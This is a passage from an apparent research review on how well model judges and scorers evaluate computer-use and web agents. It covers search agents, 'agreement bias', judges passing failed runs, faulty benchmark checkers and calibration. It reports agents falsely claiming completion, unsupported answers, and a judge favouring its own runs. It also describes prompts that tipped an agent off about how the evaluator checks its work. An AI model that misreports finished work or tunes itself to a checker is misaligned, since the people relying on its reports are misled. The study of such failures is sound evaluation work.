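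Scoring the alternatives together instead of separately added 6.3 points. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that asking for scores differently can help, although it can't show whether joint scoring is better at identifying finished tasks or only at ranking unfinished ones.

Tang and colleagues also report that Agent Alpha completed 56 of the 165 tasks that Agent S3 failed. The success rates imply a set of 361 tasks, of which Agent S3 completed 196 and Agent Alpha 232, so Agent Alpha must have failed about 20 tasks that Agent S3 completed. The net gain of 36 tasks is still well beyond chance, but the gains were uneven. Of the tasks that Agent S3 failed, Agent Alpha completed all six in the VS Code editor and 11 of 12 in the image editor GIMP, but only seven of the 58 that involve several programs. With the larger models, Agent S3 had the higher success rate on multi-program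 tasks, at 63.9% compared with 59.1% for Agent Alpha.

Some of Agent Alpha's advantage may come from its instructions. Its planning prompt describes the evaluator as a strict program that often checks web addresses, file names or page elements. For long attempts, another prompt includes a note that the task may be impossible, with examples of features that VS Code and GIMP lack. These are the two programs where Agent Alpha completed almost all the tasks that Agent S3 failed. A user's request outside the benchmark would not come with such hints. This problem affects comparisons between versions of Agent Alpha less, provided that they all used the same prompts.

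The search is also slow. On tasks that each system completed, Agent Alpha took 1,116.5 seconds on average, 3.6 times as long as Agent S3's 313.4 seconds. These averages leave out failed tasks, on which a search is more likely to use its whole budget. Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe the computation as comparable, and the limits on actions are close: three runs of up to 30 steps for Agent S3, and up to 100 scored states for Agent Alpha.

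Agent Alpha's success rate levelled off beyond five branches per state and beyond 20 iterations. Tang and colleagues plausibly conclude that the best action is usually among the model's five most likely ones, but a scorer that can't recognize the extra successes found by a larger search would produce the same plateau.

### A stronger agent without search

The 2024 gains look smaller beside the results of newer agents that don't search. Andrade and colleagues built an agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that takes one action at a time, and it completed 45% of VisualWebArena tasks without search. Their table gives 29% for best-first search and 34% for R-MCTS, both with GPT-4o.

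This doesn't mean that search had stopped being useful, because the newer agent also had a different model, a limit of 30 actions rather than the older agents' five, and an environment whose bugs and checkers Andrade and colleagues had fixed. The longer limit made little difference to GPT-4o without search, but a model better at detecting its own mistakes may use the extra steps to go back and correct them. That would give it some of the benefit of search without a separate search program.

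The older 29% figure appears to come from Yu and colleagues' repeat, because it matches their site results and token counts better than Koh and colleagues' own 26.4%. The site results for both search agents also seem to be in the wrong columns, since the figures under shopping match the ones Yu and colleagues report for classified ads. This doesn't affect the overall scores.

In this comparison, a better base agent, with more steps and cleaner tests, gained more than search had. Similarly, on OSWorld, Claude Opus 5's reported 83.4% is higher than Agent Alpha's 77.29%. To find out what search still adds, researchers would have to run a current agent with and without search, using the same model, step limit and checkers. Agent Alpha's tests with GPT-5-mini come closest, but they compare Agent Alpha with choosing among complete runs, not with a single run.

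### What a success rate leaves out

None of these success rates shows how many of the failed tasks were false finishes.

On Koh and colleagues' 200 tasks, failures fell from 151 without search to 126 with a search budget of 20. If the scorer had accepted 20% of the failures in both cases, false finishes would have fallen from 30 to 25. If a wider choice of screens had instead raised that share to 50% with search, false finishes would have risen to 63. The success rate with search would be 37.0% in either scenario.

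With the checker as scorer, the search still failed on 113 tasks, so most of the failures with GPT-4o's scores were probably on tasks where the search never found a finished state. A better scorer can't select a success on those tasks, but it can keep the agent from falsely reporting one. Success rates don't measure that improvement, although someone who relies on the agent's report would notice it.

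The search already computes a score for the state it selects, and the checker already determines whether the task succeeded. Recording both at each search budget would take little extra work and would show how often a high score went with a failed task, and whether this became more common as the search widened.

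## How often models pass finished runs that failed

Studies that test model judges on finished runs come closest to filling that gap. They take runs from an agent that doesn't use search and count how many of the failed ones the judge passes. Andrade and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests. They use the term "agreement bias" for the tendency of multimodal judges to approve flawed behaviour by an agent.

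### Twelve models as judges

Andrade and colleagues collected about 1,300 runs. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5, a small model trained to operate computers, completed 22% of the OSWorld tasks. Each judge received the instruction and every screenshot and action in the run, but not the agent's written reasoning. It labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. Partial successes counted as failures because the checkers give no partial credit.

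The table shows eight of the fourteen configurations they tested:

| Judge | True positive rate | True negative rate | VisualWebArena only, true negative | OSWorld only, true negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 31% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 42% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 47% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 92% | 64% | 55% | 73% |
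| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 52% | 76% |
| o4-mini, extended reasoning | 88% | 71% | 59% | 83% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 86% | 78% | 71% | 86% |

GPT-4.1 Mini passed nearly every successful run, but it also passed six in ten failed runs. GPT-5 passed about two in ten failed runs. All the judges passed more runs than the checkers did. The better judges were more accurate mainly because they rejected more failed runs, though they also rejected a few more successful ones.

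The true negative rates are higher on OSWorld, but a pass is less likely to be a real success there because the agent succeeded less often. The true positive and true negative rates, combined with the agent's success rate, imply that about 55% of GPT-4.1 Mini's passes were real successes on VisualWebArena and about 35% on OSWorld. For GPT-5, the shares were about 72% on VisualWebArena and 64% on OSWorld.

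### Labels, reasoning and instructions

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, Andrade and colleagues changed how they asked for the verdict. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the true negative rate:

| Request | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, no written reasoning | 91% / 44% | 97% / 60% |
| Three labels, written reasoning | 90% / 47% | 97% / 63% |
| Two labels, written reasoning | 90% / 36% | 99% / 61% |
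| Pan and colleagues' prompt | 83% / 53% | – |
| Three labels, extended reasoning | 90% / 55% | 95% / 73% |

Asking the model to write out its reasoning helped by only three points. In the published examples, the model often uses its reasoning to justify the wrong verdict instead of testing it. Extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering, helped more, but the model still passed 45% of the failed VisualWebArena runs.

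Removing the middle label did the most harm on VisualWebArena, where the true negative rate fell from 47% to 36%. With only two labels, the judge often labels a near miss a success. With three, it can label near misses "partial success", which Andrade and colleagues convert to 0, so they count as failures. Koh and colleagues' search also has a middle label but scores it 0.5, so a failed state that receives it still ranks above one that the model rejects outright.

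Pan and colleagues' prompt, which has separate rules for each type of task, raised the true negative rate to 53% but also caused more rejections of successful runs. The prompt also included only the last screenshot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

The pattern held across 28 scoring templates, including scales from 1 to 10, lettered options and lists of true-or-false statements. Andrade and colleagues also shuffled and reworded the options. Averaged over the templates, the judges labelled about 70% of runs successful, while the checkers would have passed 57%. With two labels, the judges labelled about 72% successful. When a template offered "uncertain" as an option, the judges chose it for only 1% or 2% of runs.

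Numerical scores were little better. When the judge rated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, 74% of the VisualWebArena runs landed in the top tenth of the scale, although fewer than half had succeeded. This clustering is a problem for a search, which needs different scores for different states. It also limits how much recalibration can help, because a successful run and a failed run with the same score are still assigned the same probability of success. Andrade and colleagues fitted a curve that converts scores to probabilities, using 605 runs with known outcomes, but the true negative rate rose only from 37% to 40%.

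Why models tend to pass failed runs is less clear. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings rewards pleasing answers over true ones, and that models don't always retrieve relevant information when they need it. They didn't test the first explanation directly. The second has some support, because the same models can describe the right procedure when asked before they see the run.

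### Stronger agents and unrelated judges

A natural remedy is to use a judge from another company's model family, in case models favour their own work. To test this, Andrade and colleagues had two Gemini models judge VisualWebArena runs from different agents:

| Agent | Agent's success rate | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% / 47% | 93% / 28% |
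| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 84% / 63% | – |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 80% / 63% | 85% / 42% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 63% of each weaker agent's failures, although only one of those agents is a Gemini model. It recognised 47% of the stronger agent's failures. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which come from other families, did only slightly better on those runs, at 52% and 49%. The agent's strength therefore seems to matter much more than whether it is related to the judge.

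This doesn't rule out self-preference in a search. Koh and colleagues' scoring prompt includes the agent's latest response, and a model might give a higher score when that response is written in its own style. Andrade and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this effect because they kept the agent's written reasoning from the judge.

Strong agents are harder to judge because their failures look more sensible. A weak agent often fails by clicking the same broken menu until it runs out of steps, which any judge can see. Consistent with this, judges caught a larger share of failures in longer runs. On VisualWebArena, the true negative rate, averaged over three judges, was 40% for runs of up to five steps, 46% for runs of six to 19, and 65% for longer ones. On OSWorld, it rose from 41% for runs of up to ten steps to 89% for runs of more than 30, only 2% of which succeeded.

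Length by itself probably doesn't make judging easier. The long runs in this sample came mostly from agents that were lost, and a capable agent on a task that needs 100 steps could produce long failures that are very hard to spot. The short runs, in which judges missed 60% of the failures, are more relevant to the searches described earlier, because Koh and colleagues' agent commits to at most five actions.

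### Why voting fails where averaging helped

In Koh and colleagues' search, averaging 20 verdicts instead of using one raised the success rate from 28.5% to 37.0%. But when Andrade and colleagues took the majority of eight verdicts on each finished run, the true negative rate rose only from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and fell from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. With extended reasoning, voting did not change the rate on VisualWebArena and lowered it by two points on OSWorld.

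The two results are consistent because a vote and an average use the verdicts differently. Suppose each verdict has a 70% chance of being "success" on a failed run and a 90% chance on a successful run. A majority vote over eight verdicts would pass both kinds of run more often than a single verdict would.

For a search that has to choose between the two runs, the eight verdicts are still valuable:

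| Scores used | Successful run ranks higher | Tie | Failed run ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict each | 27% | 66% | 7% |
| Average of eight verdicts each | 76% | 15% | 8% |

The average is higher for a run that nearly always passes than for one that usually passes, but a majority vote passes both.

Real verdicts on 305 VisualWebArena runs show the same effect. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, with ties counting as half. A single verdict had an AUC of 67% and a majority vote 66%. Andrade and colleagues then scored each run by the share of its eight verdicts that were "success" and fitted a curve to convert this share into a probability of success. The AUC rose to between 73% and 75%. The curve doesn't change the order of the runs, so the improvement must come from using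 the share.

A stricter cutoff on the same eight verdicts also caught more failures. Majority voting had a true positive rate of 93% and a true negative rate of 40%. With a cutoff chosen from labelled runs, the rates were 77% and 68%. But Andrade and colleagues chose that cutoff using the corrected checkers' results on 605 other runs from the same benchmark, and a user with a new task has no such labels. A cutoff of 50% on the fitted probability gave 86% and 57%.

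Averaging can't help when the model scores the failure above the success, as it might with the wrong phone case in the cart. The gain in Koh and colleagues' search suggests that the model ranked states correctly often enough to be useful, but it isn't evidence that the average score of a failed state was low.

### When the checker is wrong

All these rates depend on the outcome the judge is compared against. If a checker wrongly fails a successful run, a judge that correctly passes it is given a false positive.

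VisualWebArena's original checkers often marked successful runs as failures. Andrade and colleagues compared them with expert labels from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs that Lù and colleagues released in 2025. The checkers passed 58% of the runs that experts labeled successful and 4% of those that experts labeled failures. Together with the checkers' reported precision, these rates imply that about 15% of the runs the checkers marked as failures had succeeded. A perfect judge scored against these checkers would therefore appear to have a false positive rate of about 15%.

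Some of these errors came from the unstated requirement to open an item's own page, which Yu and colleagues had also added to the instructions. Other checkers were too lenient. In some tasks, the agent must subscribe to every forum that meets a condition, but no such forum exists, and the checker passed agents that had done nothing. Another checker looked for a picture of a given object by running an image classifier on every image on the page, including small unrelated thumbnails, and one usually matched. After the corrections, the checkers passed 92% of the human-labelled successes and none of the failures. The judge rates in the tables above use the corrected version, so these errors explain little of the bias on VisualWebArena.

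Andrade and colleagues didn't report similar corrections for OSWorld, and there the checkers' errors seem to matter more. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge its own runs on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. The judge saw the last 15 screenshots and the full list of actions. People also labelled every run. The published precision and recall imply these approximate counts for 361 runs:

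| Reference | Failed runs | Failed runs that the judge passed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scripts | 159 | 59 | 37% |
| People | 125 | 30 | 24% |

About half of the apparent false positives were runs that people considered successful. The remaining 24% is still a high rate for a strong model judging its own work.

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a verifier that can inspect files and settings as well as screens. It passed 28 OSWorld runs that the benchmark's script had failed, and by their count the script was wrong about 18 of them. Leaving those 18 out would lower the verifier's false positive rate from 13.9% to about 5.5%. In a separate audit of 814 recorded runs from three benchmarks, the verifier contradicted the official result 81 times. Another model, which saw neither the verifier's verdict nor the official label,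 agreed with the verifier in 51 of those cases. Its agreement is weaker evidence than human review because it could make the same mistakes as the verifier.

Lenient checkers, by contrast, hide some of a judge's false positives. If a checker passes an agent that bought the first search result without comparing prices, a judge that also passes it is counted as correct, and the measured false positive rate leaves out the mistake.

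### Tests against human labels

AgentRewardBench uses human labels instead of the checkers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks and four agent models, labeled by experts who agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. No judge in the original study had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed.

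Later judges did better on its VisualWebArena runs. Andrade and colleagues' ordinary judge reached a precision of 73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% with a newer OpenAI reasoning model. They attribute part of this to the failures being easy to spot, since the agents were fairly weak and bugs in the test software had left some of them stuck in loops or on "page not found" errors.

Expert labels are open to dispute too. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful and considered eight of them failures under their own guidelines. They didn't review runs marked as failures, so the sample can't show whether the annotators were too generous overall.

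WebJudge, a judge that Xue and colleagues developed in 2025 for the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, looks more reliable at first. It picks out the key points of the task, selects the most relevant screenshots and then gives a verdict. In its original evaluation it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the simpler judge from the WebVoyager benchmark. Rosset and colleagues tested both judges again on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small computer-use model from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs from the WebTailBench benchmark, and outside annotators labelled 106 from Online-Mind2Web. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the true negative rate:

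| Judge and model | 140 WebTailBench runs | 106 Online-Mind2Web runs |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 76% / 55% | 88% / 40% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 56% / 90% | 82% / 72% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 67% / 78% | 88% / 60% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 43% / 93% | 71% / 74% |

On the Online-Mind2Web runs, WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people 64% of the time. The figures imply that about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded and that WebJudge passed about 15 of them, along with 36 failed runs, so about 70% of its passes were wrong. The original evaluation used different runs and labels, so neither evaluation establishes the judge's accuracy in general.

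On the WebTailBench runs, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 passed only 10% of the failures but rejected 44% of the successes. A newer model can thus make the same judge too strict instead of biased toward agreement. On the other set, the judge with GPT-5.2 still passed 28% of the failures, so a true negative rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

People found the verdicts difficult as well. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

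κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two annotators each pass 16% of runs at random, they will agree on about 73% of them, so agreement on 88% would give a kappa of only about 0.55. The annotators of the Online-Mind2Web runs had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 with each other on whether the task was done. Rosset and colleagues' verifier had a kappa of 0.58 with the human labels, so they write that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

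When Rosset and colleagues then showed the annotators the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The reasoning may have revealed failures they had missed, which would mean people also pass runs that only look finished. But some annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation, and the experiment didn't include misleading explanations to measure how often that happens.

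Both groups' results support the finding that stronger agents' failures are harder to recognise. Cui and colleagues' Claude judge passed about 24% of the Claude agent runs that humans had labelled as failures, but only about 11% of those by the weaker UI-TARS. Self-preference could also contribute to this gap, because Claude was judging its own runs in the first case. Rosset and colleagues compared Online-Mind2Web's own judge with their verifier on a larger set. The benchmark's judge passed 23% of the Fara-7B runs that the verifier marked as failures, and 49% of the GPT-5 runs.

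More recent models score well on average but much worse on difficult runs. OSReward is a set of 1,019 human-labelled runs from four platforms, of which 284 form a hard subset. Sun and colleagues report that, as single-call judges, Claude Opus 4.8 was 89.7% accurate on the full set and 69.7% on the hard subset, while GPT-5.5 was 89.5% and 67.3% accurate. By these figures, GPT-5.5 made about 107 mistakes, 93 of them in the hard subset. If mistakes by earlier judges helped to define that subset, some of this concentration results from how the runs were selected. Even so, a search that keeps producing difficult runs would benefit little from GPT-5.5's 98% accuracy on the rest.

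A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it sees. Sun and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only the instruction and the final screenshot of runs by an agent using the same model. The judge passed 15% of the runs that the official checkers marked as failures on Android phone tasks, 28% on OSWorld and 25% in scientific software. It also rejected 25% to 40% of the successful runs, depending on the environment, perhaps because one screenshot often doesn't show enough to confirm success.

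### What the mistaken passes look like

The published cases fall into a few types. In the simplest, the agent prepares a change but never commits it. Andrade and colleagues describe a task to buy the cheapest deodorant in a category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", added the first result to the cart and stopped without checking out. The ordinary judge wrote that the agent had completed all the necessary steps. A second judge, using Pan and colleagues' rules, also passed the run.

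That agent also never compared prices, which is a separate and less visible mistake. An agent made the same mistake in a task to buy the least expensive red blanket. The judge with Pan and colleagues' rules flagged the agent's claim as misleading because it had not compared the prices of different blankets, but passed the run anyway because there was a red blanket in the cart. The judge had already detected the missing comparison, so a clearer screenshot would not have changed the verdict.

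Sometimes an agent doesn't check a condition that turns out to hold. An agent looking for the cheapest canvas print with grapes bought the first search result, for $6.99, and the checker passed it. The judge agreed, writing that the agent had correctly identified the least expensive option, although the agent had not checked this. The run counts as a true positive under the definitions used here, but the same approach would fail if a more expensive product were listed first.

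An answer can also be right without any support in the run. One task asked for the location given in a listing with a Black Friday logo. The agent answered "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)" as its first action, before opening any listing. The judge passed it and wrote that the location was on the product page, but the run contains no such page. The answer happened to match the checker's, so this run too counts as a success.

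In other cases, the screen doesn't show whether the run succeeded. Cui and colleagues point to changes in files, application settings and background processes, and note that even people struggle to judge such tasks from screenshots. In an Android example from Sun and colleagues, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. A judge that saw the final screenshot and an automatically written checking script both passed the run, although the phone's media store contained all three files.

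Hidden facts can also lead a judge to reject a run that succeeded. In another phone task, the agent queued items in a media player in the order the user asked for, but both the judge and the script marked the run as failed. Only the app's playback database showed that it had succeeded.

The last type is a screen that looks right until someone reads the details. Sun and colleagues describe three:

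- In a long desktop task, the agent exported a finished file, and every judge passed it. The text was at the top of the image instead of in the centre.
- On a shopping site, the final page showed cheap shoes. It was a keyword search, not the category page that the user wanted, and some of the prices were above the limit.
- On a phone, the agent recommended a park in a well-written answer. A map 18 steps earlier showed a closer one. Two of three judges passed the run.

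The evidence of failure is plainly visible on the shoe page and in the exported image, so missing it is a mistake of attention or perception. The closer park appears only in an earlier screenshot, which a judge given only the last few would not see. Perception errors are a particular risk in self-evaluation. In one of Andrade and colleagues' cases, the agent and the judge used the same model and both miscounted the objects in a picture, so the judge provided no independent check on the agent's count.

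Researchers chose these cases to illustrate a problem or demonstrate a better verifier, so they don't show how common each type of mistake is. A single case can show that a type of mistake occurs and what evidence would have exposed it. Ranking the types by frequency would require sorting a random sample of false positives by cause, and Andrade and colleagues only count theirs. A ranking would help developers choose which checks to add, because more screenshots could catch the mistake about the closer park and a database query could catch the extra videos, but neither would have helped with the red blanket.

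### Selection by a search

None of these samples is limited to runs that a search picked for their high scores. This matters most when the search never reaches a state where the task is complete, because it then submits the failed state with the highest score. The relevant rate in that case is how often a judge passes the most convincing failure on a task, rather than an ordinary one.

Even with GPT-5's 78% true negative rate, a search that produced five failed end states would have a 71% chance of at least one false pass if the judge's errors were independent, and a 22% chance if all five states always received the same verdict. Andrade and colleagues judged one run per task, so their results don't show where a real search would fall between these two figures.

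Even before any selection, search may make failures harder to recognise. It lets an agent back out of dead ends and abandon pages that obviously don't match the request, so fewer runs end in the loops and error pages that judges reject easily. A larger share of the remaining failures will probably resemble the cart with the wrong phone case.

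## How well models score unfinished tasks

Most of the states a search scores are unfinished. Their scores are harder to check than verdicts on finished runs, because the checker returns 0 for nearly all unfinished states.

### Three questions about one form

Suppose a user asks an agent to advertise a bicycle on a classifieds site. The form has boxes for the title, price and description, and a dropdown menu for the category. The agent has filled in the title and the price. A score for this screen could answer any of three questions:

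| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is this state the goal? | No |
| Has the agent made progress? | Yes, about half the form is complete |
| Will this agent finish from here? | 81% if each remaining action works 95% of the time |
| | 0% if the agent can't operate the menu |
| | 0% if it may take only three more actions |

The agent has to type the description, open the menu, choose a category and click "Post". If each action has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The first two answers depend only on the task and the state, but the chance of finishing also depends on the agent and how many actions it has left.

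The menu is a realistic obstacle. Andrade and colleagues found that ordinary clicks could not select menu options in the original VisualWebArena software, so agents could repeat the same useless click indefinitely. After they fixed this, an agent that relies on clicking had a much better chance of completing the same half-filled form, although the screen looked no different.

A search has to choose the state from which the agent will continue, so it needs an estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the task from each state. Progress is only a proxy for that chance. Koh and colleagues' search gives a state judged "on the right track" a score of 0.5, regardless of which agent has to finish the task.

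### Measuring calibration

A score of this kind is calibrated if it matches how often the agent finishes. Of the states scored 0.7, about 70% of continued runs should end in success. Measuring this takes five steps:

1. Save a sample of unfinished states and their scores.
2. Return to each state and let the same agent continue many times, with the same limit on actions.
3. Run the checker at the end of each continuation and record the share that succeeded.
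4. Group the states by score.
5. Compare each group's average score with its completion rate.

The following numbers are invented. They describe 100 states with 20 continuations from each:

| Average score | States | Completion rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2% | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15% | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 30% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50% | 0.40 |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of states in each group:

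0.2 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.289

The scores are therefore about 29 percentage points too high on average. One continuation per state would be enough to estimate the completion rate of a large group of states, but finding out which of two states is better requires repeated continuations from each.

The 2,000 continuations are practical to run. Andrade and colleagues rebuilt VisualWebArena to run five copies at once, which cut the average time per task from about six minutes to 50 seconds, including resets. At that speed, 2,000 full runs would take about 28 hours, and continuations are shorter than full runs.

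### Which parts of a search need calibration

The invented scores are badly calibrated, but they rank the groups correctly. A best-first search chooses its next state using only this ranking, so correcting the calibration by replacing every 0.9 with 0.50, every 0.7 with 0.30 and so on would not change its choice.

The stopping threshold does depend on calibration. A developer who sets it at 0.8 to get at least an 80% chance of success would stop the search at states from which the agent completes the task only half the time. Deciding whether to submit the result requires a separate estimate of the chance that the task is already complete. An agent that stops at the bicycle form hasn't posted anything, even if the form has an 81% chance of ending in success.

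Monte Carlo tree search needs scores with accurate values as well as the correct order, because it adds an exploration bonus to each score. Suppose the search has tried one action ten times, always scoring 0.5, and another five times, always scoring 0.1. With the standard formula and an exploration constant of c = 1, the totals are 1.02 and 0.84, so the search selects the first action again. With the corrected values of 0.15 and 0.02, the totals are 0.67 and 0.76, so it selects the second.

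A well-calibrated scorer may still not rank the states within a task usefully. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its runs on an easy task and 20% on a hard one. A scorer that gave 0.8 to every state of the easy task and 0.2 to every state of the hard one would be well calibrated, but it wouldn't help a search, which only chooses between states of the same task. Tests that pool runs from many tasks can hide this problem.

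### Ranking an expert's action

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested how well scorers choose between actions on the same page. Its benchmark, WebRewardBench, has 776 steps from 220 web tasks. Each step pairs a human expert's action with four model-proposed actions that the researchers rejected. The scorer is correct if it gives the expert's action the highest score, so random choice would be right 20% of the time.

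They compared prompted general models with their own trained scorer, also called Web-Shepherd. It learned from human demonstrations and rejected alternatives. The scorer first writes a checklist for the task, then estimates for each item the probability that the answer is "Yes" or "In Progress". Its score is the average over the L items:

score = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

The bicycle task might have four items: open the form, enter the details, choose a category and post. If the model is certain that the first is complete, the second is in progress and the others haven't started, the score is 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. The score measures progress, so it would be the same for an agent that can't operate the category menu.

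The table shows the share of steps each scorer got right when given text descriptions of the page. Mind2Web is a collection of human demonstrations on real websites, and its column shows the range over three test sets.

| Scorer | Checklist | Mind2Web, 707 steps | WebArena, 69 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 12–16% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | None | 26–34% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 32–39% | 35% |
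| GPT-4o | Supplied | 47–52% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Supplied | 35–42% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Supplied | 28–36% | 36% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | Its own | 76–80% | 94% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | Supplied | 80–86% | 96% |

GPT-4o improved a lot with the benchmark's checklist but much less with one it wrote itself. A user's new request wouldn't come with a checklist, so the lower scores are more relevant to self-evaluation. Adding screenshots usually made the prompted models worse. On WebArena, GPT-4o with the benchmark's checklist fell from 54% to 38% when screenshots were added, a difference of only 11 steps.

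Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance. Ties between scores may explain part of this. The model also proposed some of the rejected actions itself, and a model that proposes a wrong action may well score it highly.

The trained scorer's advantage may be partly specific to the benchmark. Some of the models that produced rejected actions for its training data also produced them for the test, so the scorer could have learned to recognise their typical mistakes. An action that differs from the expert's isn't always wrong, although Kim and colleagues used rules and manual checks to filter out actions equivalent to the expert's. The test also measures only the order of the scores, and each scorer judges a proposed action without seeing the screen it leads to.

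However, the advantage carried over to whole tasks. On 165 WebArena tasks, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose five actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest score:

| Scorer for GPT-4o-mini's actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.2% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.5% |

With self-evaluation but no checklist, the agent failed 13 of the 39 tasks it had completed with no scorer. By contrast, scoring with GPT-4o-mini raised performance on VisualWebArena by 5.3 points in Koh and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o-mini scored screens after each action in those experiments, which probably gave it better evidence, but the benchmark and prompt also differed.

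### Human labels for single steps

*CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, defines a correct step in a way that comes closer to what a search needs. A step is correct if

P(success | after the action) > P(success | before it)

and incorrect if the probability falls. But human annotators judged the direction of the change from recorded OSWorld runs. Nobody continued the runs to measure the two probabilities, and the definition doesn't specify which agent would continue. The annotators labelled 182 good steps and 164 bad ones, looking for good steps that weren't obvious and bad steps that seemed reasonable. They largely left out redundant steps, which they found hard to identify reliably.

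The benchmark uses two prompts. One shows the model only the run up to the current step, as in a search. The other includes the whole run. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, added newer models to the comparison. Each cell gives the share of good steps accepted, then the share of bad steps recognised:

| Scorer | Run so far | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
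| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54% / 50% | 67% / 43% |
| GLM-4.5V | 89% / 45% | 66% / 68% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95% / 37% | 70% / 72% |
| GPT-5 | 92% / 62% | 65% / 86% |
| SE-WSM-7B, trained | – | 48% / 62% |
| Shang and colleagues' method | – | 88% / 74% |

When shown only the run so far, GPT-5 accepted 38% of the bad steps and Qwen3.6-27B accepted 63%. When shown the whole run, both models caught more bad steps but also rejected more good ones. Part of this change probably comes from the wording, since the whole-run prompt also includes questions about redundant steps and the first error.

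Training did not improve accuracy on this benchmark. SE-WSM-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to judge computer-use runs, was right on 54.9% of steps, compared with 55.8% for the untrained model. Accepting every step would have scored 52.6%. The training data came from only 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, while the benchmark covers ten categories of desktop software. A trained scorer may therefore need examples from many programs before it can guide a search in an unfamiliar one.

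Shang and colleagues' method was right on 81.3% of steps, ahead of GPT-5's best result of 77.7%. The method divides a completed run into subgoals and judges each action partly by what the agent did next. A search can't use later actions when it first scores a state, because the agent hasn't taken them yet. It could score the state again after exploring further, but that would take more model calls.

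### Errors among ordinary steps

Choosing only key steps leaves out the routine actions that make up most of a run. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every executed step as correct or incorrect in runs on 278 tasks across 177 applications. Only about 500 of the 5,634 steps were errors, so a judge that approved every step would be right about 91% of the time.

They therefore report F1 for the errors, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that really were errors) with recall (the share of errors that the judge flagged):

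F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flagging every step would give an F1 of about 16%. SeekJudge, Wan and colleagues' method, turns the run into a text timeline and then questions a model about one screenshot at a time. CUAJudge, an earlier method, judges whole runs but doesn't label steps, so they added a prompt to label them.

| Method and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
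| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| SeekJudge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 49% | 43% | 46% |
| CUAJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 67% | 13% | 21% |
| SeekJudge, Qwen3-VL-8B | 41% | 20% | 27% |
| SeekJudge, trained 9B model | 45% | 33% | 38% |

Even the best system missed 57% of the errors, and about half of the steps it flagged as errors were correct. The trained 9B model matched GPT-5-mini and beat the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, but it started from a newer model than Qwen3-VL-8B, so training may not account for the whole difference. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept tasks whose outcome their system could not determine with confidence, so results on ordinary runs would probably be better.

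SeekJudge also had the whole run available, whereas a search has to score a wrong click before its consequences appear. In the bicycle task, a wrong category might become obvious only when the site displays the finished advertisement.

### Calibration and run length

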